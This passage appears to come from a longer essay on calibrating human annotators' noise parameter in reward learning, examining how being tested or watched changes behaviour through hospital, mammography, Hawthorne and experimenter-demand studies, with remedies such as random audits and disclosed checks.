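Some jobs avoid the problem because they already contain a quantity that the researcher can set. If annotators are normally told to count factual errors and prefer the summary with fewer, they apply the same rule all day, and a summary with one planted error beats a summary with four by exactly 3 errors. The households that choose between paid changes to their electricity use see a payment in every offer, so they can't tell which offers the operator uses to estimate β.

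### Why a test can push β either way

Suppose an annotator has a β of 1.5 during an announced test and 0.75 afterwards. A system that always uses 1.5 overestimates β for all the ordinary work. This causes the same harm as using a fresh annotator's β for a tired one.

If a test raised everyone's β by the same proportion, the ratios between annotators would stay the same. But suppose a colleague has a β of 1 in both phases. The test ranks the colleague below the first annotator, even though the colleague does better in ordinary work.

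Tests can also make people look worse. A radiologist who reads old scans for a study knows that no patient is waiting for the result, and the theory of rational inattention predicts that people look less closely when less is at stake. An unfamiliar screen or a missing medical history can cause more mistakes, even when the radiologist tries hard.

Whether people try harder on the test or on the real work probably depends on which seems to matter more. An annotator who must score 80% on practice items to get the job has a strong reason to concentrate on them, while a doctor has more reason to concentrate in the clinic than on a test.

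Being watched can also change the reward behind a person's choices without changing β. An annotator who knows they are being tested might pick the politer answer because they think the researcher likes politeness.

### Clean hands in front of an auditor

Hospitals have measured reactivity more directly than most workplaces, because auditors watch whether staff clean their hands and electronic sensors keep recording after the auditors leave. In *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (2014), Srigley and colleagues used a system that tracked the auditors' locations and logged every use of soap and hand rub in two hospital units over eight months.

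| Dispensers | Uses per dispenser per hour |
|---|---|
| In sight of an auditor | 3.75 |
| Out of sight at the same time | 1.48 |
| 1–5 minutes before the auditors arrived | 1.50 |
| Same dispensers in the week before | 1.07 |

Chance visits at busy times are unlikely to explain much of the difference, because the rate was low just before the auditors arrived. The rate rose in the hallways where staff could see an auditor but did not change significantly inside patients' rooms.

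A threefold increase in how often staff cleaned their hands is very large. But the sensors didn't record when cleaning was needed, so the study can't show whether staff became better at choosing the right moments.

*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, a smaller study in a Brazilian intensive care unit, did count the occasions that called for hand cleaning. Electronic counters recorded that staff cleaned their hands on 70.6% of these occasions while human observers were present and on 40.3% when no observer was there. The figure without observers covers all 24 hours of the day, so night shifts may account for some of the gap.

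If cleaning one's hands is the better option, noise alone can't explain a rate below 50%. It seems likelier that staff were busy and that the observer gave them an extra reason to stop at the dispenser. A change in reward could explain the whole rise of about 1.3 in the log-odds, with β unchanged. So although these studies are strong evidence that people react to being watched, they are weak evidence that watching makes their choices less noisy.

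The size of the effect also varies. The review *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* lists low initial compliance and ease of compliance among the factors that influence it. If annotation is similar, annotators who skim have the most room to improve during a test, and they can easily read a little more closely. Tests would then overrate careless annotators more than careful ones and hide the differences that project managers most want to find.

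### Radiologists in the clinic and in the laboratory

Reading a mammogram is closer to annotation, because the reader makes a judgement that can be right or wrong. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, asked nine experienced radiologists to read screening mammograms in a laboratory, including some they had read earlier in the clinic. On average, the radiologists did better in the clinic (p = 0.035), and their scores there were closer together (p < 0.01). Measuring β in the laboratory would presumably have underestimated it and exaggerated the differences between readers.

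The laboratory setting may not explain the whole difference. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Screening Mammography* that the radiologists in that study had computer-aided diagnosis in the clinic but not in the laboratory. In their own study they kept the conditions as similar as they could. Ten expert readers in Australia each reread 200 examinations that they had reported in the previous five years. Five of them read the examinations once in their own clinic and once in a laboratory with the same kind of equipment, and had the patients' earlier images both times. The other five read in the laboratory without the earlier images.

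On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the readers' new decisions agreed with their clinical ones at 0.72 in the clinic and 0.73 in the laboratory. Without the earlier images, agreement was 0.69. Five other readers who read one set twice under identical conditions agreed with themselves at only 0.77, so a test with the usual information came close to the highest agreement anyone could expect.

Soh and colleagues also found that overall accuracy scores tended to be higher in the tests. Readers seemed to catch more cancers without raising more false alarms, though the change in cancers caught was not statistically significant. An improvement in one of these rates with no loss in the other suggests less noise in readers' choices, and so a higher β. A reader who catches 70% of cancers and clears 82% of healthy scans might catch 79% and clear 73% if they only become more willing to call a scan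 suspicious. If their choices instead become 20% more sensitive to the evidence, they catch 73% and clear 86%.

But the way the researchers chose the scans could alone produce this improvement. They aimed for 20 cancers in each set, ten that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, although five sets had fewer missed ones. In a complete set, the reader's clinical score is therefore always 50%. If the reader normally catches 80% of such cancers and misses the rest by chance, they will catch about 80% of these 20 the second time without trying any harder. Some of the missed cancers were surely difficult, which would make the effect smaller. Still, the five additional readers caught 70% of the cancers in one of these sets, so the higher scores are not good evidence that a test makes radiologists more careful.

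*Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017), the largest of these studies, examined whether the same radiologists do well on tests and in ordinary practice. The researchers gave each of 83 American radiologists one of four test sets of 109 examinations, and 48 of them later read a fifth set. The researchers compared the results with the radiologists' records from ordinary practice.

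The radiologists caught 87% of cancers in practice, and in the test they recalled 69% of the patients that a panel of experts would have recalled. These figures can't be compared directly, because they use different standards and the test examinations were harder than average. On the same examinations, radiologists caught 72–83% of the cancers in the tests and 73–83% in the clinic, depending on the set. They also cleared more of the healthy scans in the tests, 62–69% compared with 47–62%. Most of the clinical readings came from other radiologists, so this comparison is between groups, not individuals. The similar detection rates on the same examinations suggest that much of what looks like a reaction to testing can come from the choice of questions.

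Individual radiologists' test scores predicted their performance in practice poorly. When the test sets contained 15 cancers that were hard to find, the correlation between test and practice was 0.46 for catching cancers and 0.24 for clearing healthy scans, judged against the experts' decisions. With 30 cancers in the set, the correlations were close to zero. Chance explains some of this weak relationship. The radiologists saw an average of 26 cancers each in practice, and for someone who truly catches 87% of cancers, the rate measured over 26 cases would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. But a set with twice as many cancers should measure skill more precisely, so chance is a poor explanation for the lower correlations with 30 cancers.

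Miglioretti and colleagues conclude that a test reflects practice better when its cancers are rare and hard to detect, as they are in screening. For annotation, this suggests that gold questions should be about as difficult as the normal work and should contain obvious errors no more often. It also suggests caution about ranking individuals by their test scores, even when the test describes the group fairly well.

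### The factory behind the name

People often call reactivity the Hawthorne effect, after the Hawthorne Works, a telephone equipment factory near Chicago. Between 1924 and 1927, researchers varied the lighting there and recorded how quickly women assembled switches and wound coils. According to the usual story, output rose after every change, even when the researchers dimmed the lights.

Researchers believed for decades that the data from the Hawthorne lighting experiments no longer existed. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston and concluded that they don't show the famous pattern. Output rose on the days when the lighting changed, but every change took place on a Monday. Output rose similarly on Mondays without a change, because it was very low on Saturdays.

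The longer trends are also hard to interpret. In the second year, only one of three rooms took part in the experiment, but output rose in all three, and it fell in all three over the summer. In one analysis, output was 3–4% higher during the experiments than before they began. Levitt and List describe the evidence for a subtler effect as weak.

The data measure speed at a repetitive job, so they provide almost no evidence about noise in people's choices. They are more useful as a warning about comparing a test period with an ordinary one. Researchers who calibrated annotators on Mondays and checked their ordinary work on Saturdays could easily mistake a difference between the days for a reaction to testing.

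### Guessing what the researcher wants

A person who knows they are in an experiment may try to help it succeed. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) told participants what the researchers hoped to see, to measure how much this desire to help can change behaviour. Their online experiments had about 19,000 participants and 11 standard tasks, such as sharing money, taking risks and doing a tedious job.

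Some participants read that the researchers expected people shown these instructions to work, invest or give more than usual, and others read that the researchers expected less. These hints moved behaviour by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. In a stronger version, participants read that they would be doing the researchers a favour if they did more, or less, than usual. This moved behaviour by an average of 0.6 standard deviations, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06 depending on the task.

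If the clues in a typical experiment are weaker than an explicit hint, their effects should be smaller too. Assuming they are weaker seems reasonable for most experiments, but less clearly so for calibration, where the researcher tells the participant exactly what to pursue. De Quidt and colleagues also estimate that pleasing the experimenter was worth as much to participants in their effort task as a 20% increase in pay. An annotator earning 10 cents for each correct answer would then try about as hard as one earning 12 cents with no experimenter to please.

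The experiments measured changes in average behaviour, such as how much people gave, not β, but a calibrator could use the same method. Suppose annotators who read "we expect people to take extra care here" have a β of 1.4 on a calibration task, and those who read "we expect people to take less care than usual" have a β of 1.1. If these hints are stronger than any clue in the normal instructions, then the β of annotators who aren't influenced by guesses about what the calibrator expects lies between 1.1 and 1.4. This would show how much these guesses can affect β during the test, but not how annotators behave after it.

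### When annotators recognise the questions

People can learn to spot hidden test questions. Known answers are expensive to establish, so projects tend to reuse a small number of questions, which become easier to recognise with repetition. A planted mistake may also look cruder than a natural one.

Suppose that when two options differ in reward by 1, an annotator picks the better one 70% of the time in normal work and 95% of the time when taking special care. If they recognise half of the gold questions and take special care on those, they will get 82.5% of the gold questions right. Their measured β will be 1.55, although their β in normal work is 0.85. Another annotator who recognises none of the questions will get an accurate β, so the ratio between the two annotators' measured βs will also be wrong. If the test is announced, all annotators at least know that they are being tested.

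Annotators can also pass questions to a chatbot, and a correct answer then shows the chatbot's reliability rather than their own. Questions with clear answers make good gold questions for people, but they are often easy for chatbots too, so an annotator who has read nothing can get a high score.

Whether an annotator's use of a chatbot matters depends on what the project wants to learn. If the job is to find errors in contracts, and the annotator uses the same chatbot in the same way during checks and ordinary work, the β of the two together may be what the project needs. If the job is to say which condolence letter is kinder, the project is paying for a human opinion but getting the chatbot's, and it could not detect this from correct answers to questions about dates, however many it asked.

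Annotators who use the same chatbot share its errors, so checking whether they agree won't expose the problem. Watching their screens might, but it would also make the observation more obvious, and they would again change their behavior because they were being watched, which hiding the questions was supposed to prevent.

### Making the test more like the work

Replacing gold questions regularly makes them harder to recognise, but a large pool of workers requires many of them. In the earlier example of 7,300 workers who each answer 57 questions, the project needs more than 8,300 questions with known answers if no question may go to more than 50 people. With only 200 questions, about 2,080 people would see each one.

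Auditing ordinary work afterwards also avoids this expense. The project picks some finished answers at random and asks experts to check them carefully. Annotators can't recognise an audited question because the project chooses it only after they answer. The audited questions also match the real work in difficulty and subject. At ten minutes a question, checking 57 answers takes an expert nine and a half hours for each annotator, so this suits a project with a few regular annotators better than one with thousands of short-term ones.

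Choosing the answers at random is important because experts who audit only the answers that other annotators disputed will see unusually many mistakes and difficult questions, much as the mammogram sets contained unusually many missed cancers. Audits also need experts who can establish the right answer, and, like most gold questions, audits don't measure the size of the reward gap.

The project could measure reactivity without knowing the gaps by giving the same questions to two randomly chosen groups and telling only one group that the questions are a test. Suppose every question has the same gap, and the informed group picks the better option 90% of the time and the other group 80%. The log-odds are 2.20 and 1.39, so β is about 1.6 times as high in the informed group, whatever the gap is. With 1,000 answers in each group, the standard error of the 10-point difference would be about 1.6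 points, or somewhat more if each person answers many questions.

The project could then divide everyone's β from an announced test by 1.6. This would correct the average, but not the differences between people who react strongly and people who don't react at all. The correction would also be wrong if the announcement changed people's preferences. None of the hospital, factory or laboratory studies measured β in reward learning, so this kind of experiment would be more useful to a calibrator than another study of hand washing.

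Equal pay and consequences in both phases should also help. If annotators earn money per correct answer in calibration but per item in ordinary work, they have a good reason to be careful in the first and fast in the second. Both phases could instead pay a flat rate, or both could pay for accuracy, with audits to check the ordinary work. If a correct calibration answer earns 10 cents and experts audit one ordinary answer in 20, paying €2 for each correct audited answer has the same average value. People may still respond differently to a guaranteed 10 cents than to a small chance of €2, and equal pay doesn't remove the wish to please a researcher.

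The simplest remedy is to tell annotators that checks occur throughout the work without saying where. They then have the same belief about being checked on every task, and any extra care improves their ordinary answers as well as their answers to the checks. The extra care may not last. *Out of sight, out of mind* (Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski, 2020) found that auditors affected hand cleaning only for a limited time. This fading mostly helps a calibrator, since a β measured after people have got used to the checks should describe their later work better than one measured on the first morning.

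General disclosure doesn't help when the calibration reward is announced, because people can still tell from the unfamiliar scoring rule when the test begins and ends. If the project has no other way to calibrate and the test decides who gets the work, it could assume that the β estimated from the announced test is probably too high and use a lower value. For volunteers with nothing at stake, it is unclear whether β should be adjusted up or down.

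### The cost of testing people secretly

Annotators who don't know about hidden checks can't agree to them or challenge mistakes in the answer key, and they may lose work because of the results. Mistakes in the key do the most damage to the reputation of the most careful annotators. Suppose 5% of the known answers are wrong and every question has a gap of 4. An annotator who never makes an error will appear to get 95% right, which gives an estimated β of 0.74. With a correct key, the estimate would be infinite.

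Secret checks can also reveal more about workers than a project needs. An hour-by-hour record of someone's accuracy might show that they are ill or have a second job, and a worker who accepted occasional quality checks may not have expected to reveal that.

Telling people about the checks in general terms removes much of the objection, and researchers already do something similar. The readers in the study by Soh and colleagues consented to take part without knowing its specific aims or how many cancers the sets contained. Miglioretti and colleagues told their radiologists that the sets contained more cancers than usual, but not how many more. Annotators could likewise be told before they start that some questions have known answers and what the results will affect.

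The project should pay people for the time that checks take and let them dispute a result. A dispute reveals a gold question, so the project has to retire it, which adds to the cost. If the project uses β only to weight answers, and not to dismiss people or cut their pay, an error does less harm to the annotator. Lower stakes also give annotators less reason to act differently when they are tested, although they may concentrate less on the test too.
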